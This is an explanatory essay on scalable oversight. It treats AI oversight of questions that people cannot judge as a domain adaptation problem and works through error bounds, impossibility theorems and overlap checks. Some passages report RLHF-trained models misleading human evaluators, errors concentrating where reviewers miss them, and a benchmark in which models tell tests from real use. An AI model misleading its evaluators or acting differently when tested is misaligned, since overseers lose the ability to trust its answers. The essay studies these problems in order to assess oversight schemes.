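# What any oversight scheme must assume about questions beyond human competence

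## When the answers lie beyond what people can check

People oversee AI systems mostly by judging what the systems produce, and how well this works depends on the question. A software engineer who receives a twenty-line program from an AI can read it, run it on a few awkward inputs and say with some confidence whether it works. Suppose the AI then gives the same engineer a four-hundred-page argument that its successor will be safe to release. The argument reads well throughout but rests on concepts that no expert has met before, and the engineer's colleagues are no better able to find a flaw. The engineer can still approve or reject it, but nobody knows how reliable that verdict is.

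AI has already produced work that experts cannot follow. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines in the programming language Lean, with no accompanying paper in ordinary language. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that mathematicians are struggling to understand it. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. This was possible because computer programs can check a Lean proof that no person understands, but no such program exists for the safety argument.

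An *oversight scheme* is a procedure by which people, with or without AI help, train or check an AI system. The *source regime* is the set of questions whose answers people can judge reliably. These questions supply the scheme's trustworthy evidence, because they can be given trustworthy labels (a label is the answer recorded as correct). The *target regime* is the set of questions on which the AI will be used but whose answers people cannot judge reliably. The short program belongs to the source regime and the safety argument to the target regime. Anyone who relies on a scheme for the safety argument is hoping that something learned from questions like the short program still holds in the target regime.

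Research on this problem is called *scalable oversight*, a term from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which treated the difficulty largely as a shortage of time for human evaluation. Ideally, an AI that cleans an office would learn from what its user thinks after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so developers rely on signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis from time to ability, defining the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

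In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, Ansh Radhakrishnan describes two broad approaches to this problem. One is to strengthen the overseer, usually with AI help, until it can judge the harder answers. The other is to leave the overseer weak and try to make the capable system generalise correctly from imperfect labels to questions the overseer can't judge. Radhakrishnan recommends mixing the two freely. For now, this is more research than practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

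### The domain adaptation problem

Learning theorists have studied the same step in a more ordinary setting, under the name *domain adaptation*. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who trains a spam filter on a work mailbox and then installs it at home. Because the filter was trained almost entirely on professional mail, it marks many personal messages as spam. The task is the same in both mailboxes, but the mail is different, and only the work mail has labels.

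Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, sets it out formally. Take the simplest case, in which every input x has the label 0 or 1. Inputs in the source regime follow a probability distribution Q, and inputs in the target regime follow a distribution P. In each regime a *labelling function* gives the correct answer to each input: fQ in the source regime, fP in the target regime. Whether these are the same function is already an assumption. The learner receives

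- a labelled sample from Q, that is, inputs x together with their labels fQ(x);
- an unlabelled sample from P, that is, inputs alone;

and produces a rule h that assigns a label to any input. The rule has an error in each regime:

errQ(h) = the probability that h(x) ≠ fQ(x), for x drawn from Q

errP(h) = the probability that h(x) ≠ fP(x), for x drawn from P

The goal is a small target error, errP(h), but the learner can measure only the source error, errQ(h). If the filter mislabels 30 out of 1,000 fresh work emails, its source error is about 3%. The target error can't be estimated this way because the home emails have no labels. They show how the two mailboxes differ, but not which home emails the filter mislabels. The target error might be 3% or 60%, and both samples would look the same, so every guarantee in this theory depends on some assumption that relates P to Q.

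Oversight has the same parts.

| Element | Spam filter | Oversight of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An email | A question, often of the form "Is this program (or argument) correct?" |
| Label | Spam or not spam | The correct answer |
| Labeller | The owner of the mailbox | Human reviewers, alone or with AI help |
| Learner | The filter | The AI system in training, or a second model that learns to judge its answers |
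| Source (Q) | Work mail | Questions on which the reviewers judge reliably |
| Target (P) | Home mail | Questions on which the AI will be used and the reviewers cannot judge reliably |

### Where oversight is harder than the textbook problem

The home emails are already in the mailbox when the user starts to adapt the filter. This matters because Ben-David describes situations in which no learner can succeed without data from the target, even under strong assumptions. In oversight, the target inputs may not exist yet. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a possible future in which AI agents do most of the research on making AI safe, propose their own research paradigms, and write safety assessments that increasingly use concepts unfamiliar to humans. A team training such an agent today cannot collect a sample of those assessments,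 because the sample only starts to accumulate once the agent is at work. The sample can then help the people who check the agent, but it comes late for the team that trained it, unless that team keeps training the agent on the new material.

Textbook treatments assume that the labels are correct. Labels from human reviewers instead follow the *human verdict function*, the rule that gives the answer people would approve for each input, right or wrong. In the source regime, this function agrees with the labelling function almost everywhere. Somebody has to decide where that regime ends, but people do not generally notice when their own judgement becomes unreliable. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes mistakes caused by haste or inattention from mistakes on tasks so hard that people judge them badly even with perfect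 information and plenty of time. Careless mistakes tend to scatter and largely cancel over many labels, but a learner that fits its labels well will also learn any error that most reviewers share. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists reliable oversight in the presence of such errors as a research frontier.

Finally, an AI system writes the answers that people label, whereas a spam filter does not write the mail it sorts, and training pushes the AI towards answers people like. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how this affects people's judgement of the answers. Across three experimental set-ups, RLHF substantially raised human approval but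 barely raised correctness. On programming tasks, the share of wrong verdicts among human evaluators rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. These programs were never a secure source regime, since nearly a third of verdicts were wrong at the outset, but the increase is worrying. Training had made the answers harder to judge even though the tasks were no harder, so a reliability figure from before training is a poor guide to reliability afterwards. The AI need not intend to deceive for this to happen. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, optimisation for human approval is enough to concentrate the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

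### Where competence ends

Whether people can check an answer depends on who they are, how much time they have and which tools they can use. Bowman and colleagues illustrated this in a small experiment. They gave participants five minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, which an educated adult could answer after reading the story for 15 to 30 minutes. Four of the five participants together scored 49%, while the fifth scored 89%. On a set of specialised exam questions, the figures were 57% and 84%. The experimenters excluded both high scorers from the results because the experiment needed people who lacked something the AI could supply. The others then worked with an AI assistant that they knew to be unreliable. They beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 percentage points and the assistant's own score by about 10. With only five participants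 per task, the exact numbers are rough, but some people could clearly answer questions that others could not, or that they themselves could not answer under other conditions.

Having too much output to review is a different problem from having output that no expert can judge, and assessors need to treat the two differently. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI now writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human review long before the output exceeds what experts could understand. If reviewers could judge any given piece of code but lack the time to judge all of it, they can study a random sample thoroughly and obtain trustworthy labels for that kind of work. Such code therefore belongs to the source regime, even if people read very little of it. Sampling doesn't help when no expert can judge the answer,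 because reviewers then can't produce trustworthy labels on any budget.

The boundary also does not follow difficulty. Radhakrishnan distinguishes tasks that people can do themselves, tasks whose results they can only evaluate, and tasks where they can do neither, but doubts that this ranks tasks from easy to hard. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as difficult as making advanced AI safe, but people may have worked more on cryptography and learned to evaluate it. Much depends on whether a task has clear success criteria. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on it, as with a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" if it rests on judgement and reasonable experts may differ. The Riemann proof is crisp, so people could establish that it is right even though it is unreadable.

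Some tasks of judgement are easy to oversee. Anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the criteria. Oversight is hard when human judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. Experiments could correct that mistake, but an error in a safety assessment of a powerful AI may come to light only through the accident the assessment should have prevented. In practice, tasks of judgement are also mixed with tasks that have clear criteria. The code for a safety test is easy to check, but choosing which behaviours to test for takes judgement, and a reviewer who confirms that the code runs has not examined that choice.

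### Training signal or check

People use oversight for two purposes, which require different assumptions. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes both in the case where a cheaper AI system judges on people's behalf. During training, the cheaper system's scores shape the system it oversees, and after release it monitors that system.

A training signal is applied before the system meets the target regime. It can tolerate a fair number of random mistakes, but a system trained on verdicts on Q must then behave well on P, where nobody may be looking. The signal must also remain reliable as training repeatedly pushes the system towards whatever earns a good score.

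A check looks at the finished system, and often at its answers in the target regime. It depends less on the system's ability to generalise and more on the overseer's, because the overseer must recognise bad answers of a kind for which no trustworthy labels exist. According to the DeepMind paper, limited, expensive oversight should keep a system from doing harm in the average case, but may not prevent rare failures, particularly when conditions shift. If one answer in 10,000 is seriously harmful, a system that gives a million answers will give about a hundred harmful ones, but even perfect reviewers who examine 1,000 answers at random have about a 90% chance of seeing none of them.

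A scalable oversight protocol can be used both to train an agent and to test it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that developers might train an agent on an easier substitute task, then use a protocol to test whether it has generalised to the real one. If the same protocol has already supplied the training signal, a pass is weaker evidence, because training has selected for answers that pass.

### What an assessor has to ask

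The order of the questions matters, since nobody can compare two regimes that nobody has written down.

1. Does the scheme provide a training signal, a check on a finished system, or both?
2. Which questions make up the source regime and which the target regime, given the reviewers, hours and tools that the scheme will really have?
3. What must be true of the two regimes for success in the source regime to carry over?
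4. Does whatever is likely in the target regime also turn up, at least sometimes, in the source regime?
5. Do human verdicts still match the correct answers as the questions approach the limit of what people can judge, and after training has worked on the answers?
6. What further assumptions does the scheme's own method bring in, whether it relies on generalisation or breaks hard questions into parts that people can check?
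7. Which of these assumptions can someone test without correct answers from the target regime, and how much support do experiments that imitate that regime give to the rest?
8. What will the people in charge do if one of the assumptions turns out to be false?

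## What must be assumed for training on one regime to carry over to another

Suppose a team trains an AI judge on questions that people can answer, and its verdicts match the trustworthy labels 97% of the time. To rely on the judge for questions that people can't answer, the team must assume something that connects the two regimes. Learning theorists have found two assumptions that are sufficient together. They have also proved that the assumption most people think of first, that correct answers are the same in both regimes, can't replace either one.

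### The error bound

A learner chooses its rule from a *hypothesis class*, H. This might be the set of all straight-line separators, or every function that a neural network of a certain design can compute. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, proved that the target error of every rule h in H is at most its source error plus two further terms:

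errP(h) ≤ errQ(h) + d + λ

The *discrepancy*, d, measures how much the inputs of the two regimes differ, using only the rules in H. For any two rules in H, the set of inputs on which they disagree has one probability under Q and another under P. The largest gap between these two probabilities, across all pairs of rules, is d. (Some papers define d as twice this gap and halve it in the bound.) A difference between the regimes that changes none of these probabilities does not count towards d.

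The *joint error*, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that a single rule in H can achieve. A small λ means that H contains at least one rule that works in both regimes, but it does not guarantee that the learner will find it.

The proof is short and shows what each term does. Let h* be the rule that achieves λ.

1. Wherever h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong there too or the two rules disagree. So errP(h) is at most errP(h*) plus the target probability that h and h* disagree.
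2. By the definition of d, that target probability exceeds the source probability that they disagree by at most d.
3. Wherever the two rules disagree on a source input, one of them is wrong. So the source probability of disagreement is at most errQ(h) + errQ(h*).
4. Adding these up gives errP(h) ≤ errQ(h) + d + errQ(h*) + errP(h*), and the last two terms are λ.

If the judge has a source error of 3%, d is 5% and λ is 2%, its target error is at most 10%. The team can estimate the source error from labelled source questions and, provided that H is not too rich, d from unlabelled source and target questions. Larger samples make both estimates more precise. But λ includes a target error, so estimating it requires target labels, and Redko and colleagues list it as the term that nobody can estimate from the data at hand. The owner of a spam filter can solve this by labelling fifty home emails.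 In oversight nobody can supply the labels, so any figure for λ is somebody's judgement about the target regime.

Ben-David and colleagues measured most of these quantities on a task where target labels existed. They trained a program on financial news to tag words by part of speech, then tested it on biomedical abstracts. They represented the words in three ways: by all of the roughly three million original features, by a random compression of those features to 200 numbers, and by structural correspondence learning, which describes each feature by how often it occurs alongside features common in both kinds of text. The distance in the table approximates d, rescaled so that 1 means a linear rule can separate the two kinds of text perfectly.

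| Representation | Training loss on financial news | Estimated distance | Tagging error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.003 | 0.90 | 25.3% |
| Random compression | 0.254 | 0.11 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.11 | 21.6% |

Random compression made the two kinds of text look alike by throwing away information the tagger needed, and it gave the worst result of the three. Similar-looking inputs are therefore of little use on their own. The first row shows that the bound also predicts the actual error poorly. At a distance of 0.90 it guarantees almost nothing, yet the tagger got about three words in four right. When d or λ is large, the bound no longer guarantees a low error, but the actual error may be high or low.

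### Why shared labels are not enough

Many adaptation methods instead assume a *shared labelling function*, meaning that an input has the same correct label in both regimes (fQ = fP). Statisticians call this the covariate shift assumption. It looks safe in oversight, because whether a program has a bug doesn't depend on whether anyone can find it, but it only constrains inputs that can occur in both regimes. If no target input occurs in the source, the assumption holds automatically, whatever the target labels are.

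Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked whether a shared labelling function could at least take the place of one of the two terms in the bound. They proved that it can't:

- A shared labelling function and a small λ do not suffice if d may be large.
- A shared labelling function and a small d do not suffice if λ may be large.

In both cases, however small λ (or d) is required to be, there are distributions Q and P for which learning can fail badly. For every learner and any sample size, some labelling function satisfies the assumptions but gives the learner a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. Tossing a coin does as well on yes-or-no questions. The theorems need only mild conditions on H. The one about small d, for example, covers any class whose *VC dimension* is much smaller than the number of possible inputs.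 The VC dimension measures how flexible H is by the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way.

The same construction proves both theorems. Let Q and P have no inputs in common, and let g and g′ be two labelling functions that agree on every source input and give opposite labels to every target input. Let h be the rule that any learner produces from its data. On each target input, h agrees with exactly one of g and g′, because there are only two labels. The target error of h if g is correct and its target error if g′ is correct therefore sum to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more.

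More data can't help, because the labelled source sample and the unlabelled target sample look the same whether g or g′ is correct. The samples the learner might receive fall into two groups, those that lead it to an error of at least 1/2 under g and the rest, which lead it to an error above 1/2 under g′. One of these groups has a probability of at least 1/2. If it is the first, we take g as the correct labelling function, and otherwise g′, so the learner has an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

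A learner can still do well on some targets. One that always chooses g is perfect whenever g is correct, but nothing in the data supports that choice.

The argument also works in a milder and often more realistic case, where g and g′ disagree on only a fraction r of target questions. The learner's errors under g and g′ then sum to at least r, so no learner can guarantee an error below r/2. For example, if two accounts of correctness fit all the source data equally well but disagree on 20% of target questions, no learner can guarantee an error below 10%.

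### Odd and even points

Ben-David and colleagues illustrate the case of small d with points on a line. The source inputs are the odd numbers 1, 3, 5, …, 2n − 1 and the target inputs are the even numbers 0, 2, 4, …, 2n − 2, with every number in a regime equally likely. Odd numbers have the label 0 and even numbers the label 1. H consists of threshold rules, each of which assigns 1 to every number below some cut-off and 0 to the rest.

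The two regimes share a labelling function, since no number occurs in both. For each regime on its own, H also contains a perfect cut-off, which lies below all the numbers for the source and above them all for the target.

To find d, note that two threshold rules disagree exactly on the numbers between their cut-offs. Odd and even numbers alternate there, so the stretch contains at most one more of one kind than of the other. Each number has probability 1/n in its own regime, which gives

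d = 1/n

To find λ, put the cut-off just after the k-th even number. The rule then gets n − k of the n target inputs wrong and k − 1 of the n source inputs, and the two errors sum to (n − 1)/n. Every other cut-off gives a sum of 1. So

λ = 1 − 1/n

With n = 1,000, the discrepancy is 0.001, so the two sets of inputs look almost identical when compared using threshold rules. But a learner that fits the source data perfectly must place its cut-off no higher than 1. It then gets at most one target input right, the number 0, so its target error is at least 99.9%.

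Suppose only the target labels change, from g to g′, so that the even numbers are also labeled 0. The samples and the learner's rule stay the same, but the rule's target error is now at most 0.1%. Comparing inputs can't distinguish g from g′, because they differ only in labels that the learner never sees.

An AI developer might likewise show that its test questions match deployment questions in length, topic and rated difficulty. This would be evidence that d is small for rules that depend on those features, but it would provide no evidence about λ.

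### Reweighting the source data

When d is large, a common remedy is *reweighting*, which counts some source examples more heavily than others so that the weighted sample resembles the target inputs. Ben-David and colleagues built a pair of tasks to show how reliable this is.

Let the inputs be numbers between 0 and 1, and let H again consist of threshold rules. Source inputs are spread evenly over the whole range. Those between 0.7 and 0.9 have the label 0, and the rest have the label 1. Target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. Their correct label is 1 in task A and 0 in task B.

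Without reweighting, the learner chooses the cut-off with the lowest source error. A cut-off at 0.7 mislabels only the inputs from 0.9 to 1, which are 10% of source inputs. A cut-off at 1 mislabels those from 0.7 to 0.9, which are 20%. The learner therefore chooses 0.7 and labels every target input 0. With reweighting, it counts only the source examples between 0.9 and 1, where the target inputs lie. These all have the label 1, so the learner moves the cut-off up to 1 and labels every target input 1.

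| Method | Cut-off | Source error | Target error in task A | Target error in task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.7 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Reweighting | 1 | 20% | 0% | 100% |

The second row holds in the limit of large samples. The source data and the target inputs are the same in both tasks, yet reweighting turns total failure into total success in one and does the reverse in the other. The two terms of the bound differ little between the tasks, since d is 0.9 in both and λ is 0.2 in task A and 0.1 in task B.

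As described, task B breaks the shared labelling function, since numbers between 0.9 and 1 have the label 1 in the source and 0 in the target. The odd-and-even trick fixes this by placing a fine grid over the stretch from 0.9 to 1, with source inputs there only on odd-numbered points and target inputs only on even-numbered points. No input then occurs in both regimes, so the labelling function is shared in both tasks. Task A's labels serve as g and task B's as g′. If the target interval has width ε instead of 0.1, and the stretch of zeros runs from 1 − 3ε to 1 − ε, then λ is at most 2ε, which can be made arbitrarily small. This proves the theorem about small λ.

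An oversight method similar to reweighting is to train mainly on the hardest questions that people can still judge, on the grounds that these most resemble the target. This works in task A, because the hard cases near the boundary follow the same pattern as the cases beyond it. In task B the few cases near the boundary are misleading, and the broad pattern of the easier questions is a better guide. Anyone choosing between the two training mixes is making an assumption about the target regime and should state it.

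### Overlap and the amount of data

In these constructions the source never contains a target input. Ben-David and colleagues point out that giving each missing input a very small source probability would change the constructions little, so such a small overlap would not solve the problem. The question is then how much overlap and data a learner needs.

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, proved a lower bound under assumptions that look very generous. The labelling function is shared. The weight ratio C, which is the smallest value of source probability divided by target probability, is at least 1/2, so every target input turns up in the source at least half as often as in the target. The learner also knows a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a rule with no target error at all. Even so, no learner can promise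 a target error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ unless the number of source and target examples together reaches

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|)

where |X| is the number of possible inputs, and ε + δ is less than 1/2.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the source is spread evenly over all inputs, half labelled 1 and half labelled 0 with no discernible pattern, and the target is spread evenly over one of the two halves. The learner is given this information, so it only has to determine whether "always 1" or "always 0" is perfect on the target. To do that, it needs an input that appears in both samples, because the source sample then supplies the label. This is a version of the birthday problem, in which a shared birthday becomes likely in a group of about two dozen people, roughly the square root of 365. With |X| possible inputs, a shared input becomes likely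 when the samples reach roughly the square root of |X|.

If each input is a string of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, |X| is 2^100. With ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 9 × 10^14 examples. Each extra bit multiplies the bound by about 1.4.

The error bound is consistent with this. "Always 1" and "always 0" disagree on every input, so d is 0, but the rule that is perfect on the target gets half the source wrong, so λ is 1/2. With overlap, success on the source carries over to the target when a learner can achieve a very low source error, but no rule available to the learner here comes close to that.

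Redko and colleagues note that a single labelled target example would settle the matter. Unlabelled target examples also help. Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which most of the huge sample can be unlabelled target inputs, and the labelled part need only be as large as ordinary learning requires.

Even with unlimited source data, a learner may still need to see target inputs. Redko and colleagues repeat an example of three points on a line, where the two outer points have the label 1 and the middle point has the label 0. Each point makes up a third of the source. The target consists of the middle point and one of the outer points, in equal parts. If the learner must produce a rule that cuts the line only once, it has to get one of the three points wrong. Without target data, it can't tell which outer point is absent from the target, and a wrong choice mislabels half of the target.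 A few unlabelled target inputs make the choice trivial. A team that trains an agent before the agent's future work exists faces the same problem whenever the agent is too simple, or too constrained, to be right everywhere.

### Smooth labels

The lower bound depends on labels that follow no pattern, so the learner can't use one input's label to predict those of its neighbours. In real tasks, nearby inputs usually have similar labels. Ben-David describes an assumption, *probabilistic Lipschitzness*, that makes this precise.

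If each input is described by k numerical features between 0 and 1, we can measure the distance between any two inputs. A labelling function is strictly smooth, with steepness L, if the labels of any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. For labels of 0 and 1, inputs with opposite labels must then be at least 1/L apart, and few natural tasks have such a clean gap. The probabilistic version allows some inputs to break the rule, by having another input too close for how much their labels differ, as long as the probability of drawing such an input is at most φ(L). In practice, this means that few inputs fall near the boundaries between labels.

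Under this assumption a very simple learner has a guarantee. It gives each target input the label of the nearest source example, and needs no target data to train on. With m labelled source examples, a shared labelling function and a weight ratio of at least C between the two regimes' probabilities for small boxes of inputs, its expected target error is at most

2 · opt + φ(L) + (4L√k / C) · m^(−1/(k + 1))

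Here opt is the lowest target error any rule can achieve, which is 0 if every input has one definite label. The last term shrinks as m grows, so more source data now helps. Smoothness rules out the trick with odd and even points, because a target point lying close between two source points can no longer have the opposite label.

The price is the number of features. Suppose that opposite labels are always at least 0.1 apart, so that L is 10 and φ(10) is 0, and that C is 1/2. To bring the guaranteed error down to 10%, the formula asks for about 1.4 billion examples with two features, and about 3 × 10^37 with ten. Some of this is slack in the formula, but not all. According to a second lower bound that Redko and colleagues report, even with strictly smooth labels, C of at least 1/2 and d of 0, no learner can promise success on every such task with fewer than

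√((L + 1)^k · (1 − 2(ε + δ)))

examples in total. With L = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1 that is about 125,000 examples for ten features and about 9 × 10^51 for a hundred.

Smoothness therefore helps only if someone can describe the questions by a few features so that questions with similar features have the same correct answer. This is plausible for photographs of buses but harder for proofs and programs, since reversing one inequality can make a valid argument invalid while leaving it looking almost the same. An AI system's internal representation may well be a better guide than wording to which questions share an answer. But people can check this only on questions whose answers they know, so they must again assume that it holds in the target regime.

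### What the theorems leave open

Training on one regime may still carry over to another. Ben-David and colleagues say that adaptation clearly works in practice, in animals and people as well as in machines. Their theorems are about what can be guaranteed, and they have three limits that matter for judging an oversight scheme.

These results are worst-case. For each learner they give one target on which it fails, but they do not show that such targets are common. The paper that introduced the error bound acknowledged such examples, but stated the belief that realistic problems do not contain them when H is rich enough, because the correct labelling is usually about equally simple in both regimes. This belief is reasonable for tagging words, and anyone can check it by labelling some biomedical text. It may also be true for safety assessments, but nobody can check it that way.

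Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, analyse the average case instead of the worst case. They assume that the learner knows the prior probability of each combination of source, target and labelling function, and they derive the best possible learner under that assumption. Some uncertainty about target labels can remain after this learner has seen all the data. They measure it as an entropy and prove that it sets a lower bound on every learner's error, even with unlimited samples. If g and g′ are equally probable given the source data, the best expected error is 50%. If g has a probability of 99%, a learner that chooses it has an expected error of 1%. This is far more hopeful than the worst case, but the source data fit g and g′ equally well, so the 99% must come from somewhere else.

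The results also depend on H. If the learner in the example of odd and even numbers had assumed from the start that only parity matters, its class would contain just two rules, "even numbers are 1 and odd numbers 0" and the reverse. The source data single out the first. Since the two rules disagree on every number, d is 0, and if the first rule is correct, λ is also 0. The bound then guarantees a target error of 0, whereas with thresholds it allowed an error of 100% from the same data. But if the correct labels are g′, which is 0 everywhere, the parity assumption makes the learner get every target input wrong, and λ for this class is 1. Making H larger does not remove the need for an assumption. A class that contains every possible rule lowers λ to 0, because some rule is always right in both regimes, but it raises d to 1, because some pair of rules differs on exactly the target inputs.

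*A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning* (2024) defines the *weak modulus of transfer* as the worst target error among rules in H whose source error is at most some small ε. If the modulus is small, any rule that does well on the source also does well on the target, so it doesn't matter which one training finds. For threshold rules on the odd and even numbers, with n = 1,000 and ε = 0, the modulus is 1 if g is correct and 0.001 if g′ is. People who argue that an AI that performs well on checkable questions will also perform well on the others are claiming either that the modulus is small or that training favours the better rules among those that fit, and each claim needs its own evidence.

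Finally, the theorems leave room for further assumptions that rule out g or g′. Well-chosen assumptions can make target guarantees useful again, as *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) points out. According to *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023), a shared labelling function can be enough if the inputs of the two regimes overlap, or if the form of the labelling function is known. Knowing the form works even without overlap. Suppose the correct label is known to be 1 below a single cut-off and 0 above it. If the source data place the cut-off at 0.4, then an input of 0.9 has the label 0, even though nothing like it appeared in the source.

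Another way to avoid these impossibility results is to obtain some target labels, since the results all apply only to learners that have none. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues, 2010) shows how to combine a small number of labelled target examples with a large labelled source sample. In oversight, such labels may arrive late, for example when a prediction comes true or a system fails, and even a few could help more than many additional source labels. A scheme can also offer a weaker guarantee, in which a test accepts or rejects the target inputs before anyone relies on the answers.

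These results remain part of current theory. Zhao's (2026) monograph on deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence*, includes a section on adaptation bounds and impossibility. The main change since 2010 has been in the supply of candidate assumptions, and Ben-David and colleagues proposed three requirements for judging them. An expert in the subject should be able to form a reasonable view of whether the assumption holds for the task at hand, and the assumption should be mathematically expressible and strong enough to yield a guarantee. They had the impression that very few of the assumptions then in use met all three requirements.

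Without any mathematics, an assessor can ask the designers of a scheme to write down a rule, g′, that fits every trustworthy label they have but gives wrong answers in the target regime. Such a rule nearly always exists, and in oversight the obvious candidate is to give whatever answer people would approve. The assessor can then ask which assumption excludes g′, and why an expert should believe that assumption about questions no expert can answer.

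## Checking whether the two regimes overlap

If correct labels are the same in both regimes, the next thing to find out is how often the source contains the kind of question that the target will bring. The weight ratio C, the smallest value of source probability divided by target probability, measures this. Ben-David shows that a shared labelling function and a positive C give a bound for every rule h:

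errP(h) ≤ errQ(h) / C

By the definition of C, no input is more than 1/C times as likely in the target as in the source. The correct labels are the same in both regimes, so a rule is wrong on the same inputs in both. The total probability of those inputs is therefore at most 1/C times as large in the target as in the source.

For an AI judge with a source error of 1%, the bound gives the following.

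| Weight ratio C | Highest possible target error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 50% |
| 0.001 | no guarantee |

The 50% target error can actually occur. Suppose every target question is of a kind that makes up 2% of the source questions, and the judge gets half of these wrong and everything else right. Its error is then 1% on the source and 50% on the target.

A very low source error can make up for a small C, but the team has to show that the error is that low. With C = 0.001, guaranteeing a target error of 5% requires a source error of 0.005%, or one mistake in 20,000. Even if the judge makes no mistakes in testing, the team needs about 60,000 trustworthy labels to be 95% confident of that rate. Reviewers who make more than one mistake in 20,000 answers can't supply those labels. Ben-David notes more generally that the bound can become meaningless when the source error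 cannot fall below some floor.

Taken literally, C is always 0 in oversight, because no question belongs to both regimes. Only kinds of questions can overlap, so an assessor has to describe each question by features, such as its topic, its length or a neural network's numerical representation of it. The bound then covers rules that use only those features, provided that questions with the same features have the same correct answer in both regimes.

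### Training a classifier to tell the regimes apart

The usual check needs inputs from both regimes but no correct answers.

1. Collect equal numbers of source and target inputs and mark each with its regime.
2. Train a classifier on most of them to estimate s, the probability that an input with given features comes from the source.
3. For the inputs held back, compute s/(1 − s), which estimates source probability divided by target probability. An s of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1, and an s of 0.02 gives about 0.02.
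4. Plot the ratios on a logarithmic scale, then read the target inputs with the lowest ones next to the most similar source inputs.

*Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends the plot as the simplest way to spot missing overlap, because the logarithms become extreme where two distributions overlap little.

A handful of odd inputs can push C to 0, so the share of poorly covered inputs is more informative than the minimum. Choose a threshold c, and let r be the share of target inputs whose ratio is below c. At worst the rule gets all of those wrong, so

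errP(h) ≤ errQ(h) / c + r

If 3% of target inputs have a ratio below 0.2, a judge with a source error of 1% has a target error of at most 5% + 3% = 8%.

A classifier can give stronger evidence against overlap than for it. Suppose it labels 90% of target inputs and 0.9% of source inputs as target. Target inputs are then a hundred times more likely to get that label, so C is at most 0.01, ignoring sampling error, even if the classifier is crude. But if the classifier fails to separate the regimes, a better one might still succeed.

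Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *EvalDetectBench* to find out whether language models can tell tests from real use. They asked 12 models to judge whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation (413 did) or from deployment (333 did). They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. A question that worked well on one model could score near chance on another, so an assessor who tried only one might have concluded that the regimes overlapped. The opposite error is also possible, because a classifier may separate two regimes by something that has no bearing on the correct answer. Which model had generated a deployment transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in ratings, although this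 has nothing to do with whether the transcript comes from a test. The assessor therefore needs to find out what the classifier relies on.

### Long texts and programs

With long inputs the estimated ratios become unreliable. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that a classifier can separate two distant distributions almost perfectly while its ratios are badly wrong. This "density-chasm problem" appeared once the *KL divergence* exceeded about 20. The KL divergence is the average, over inputs from one distribution, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each input is in that distribution than in the other. At 20, a typical target input is about 500 million times likelier in the target than in the source. Long texts easily reach this level because the log ratios add up across words. If each word of a 1,000-word text is on average 2% likelier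 in the target, the total is about 20. More data helps only slowly. In a toy problem with a single unknown parameter, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

When the two regimes are this far apart, the bound guarantees nothing, so the exact ratio hardly matters. But these cases are hard to distinguish from milder ones. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) shows that when a classifier can separate a finite sample perfectly, its ratio estimates can grow towards infinity even though the true ratios are moderate. A small sample of long documents may therefore suggest that the regimes don't overlap when they partly do.

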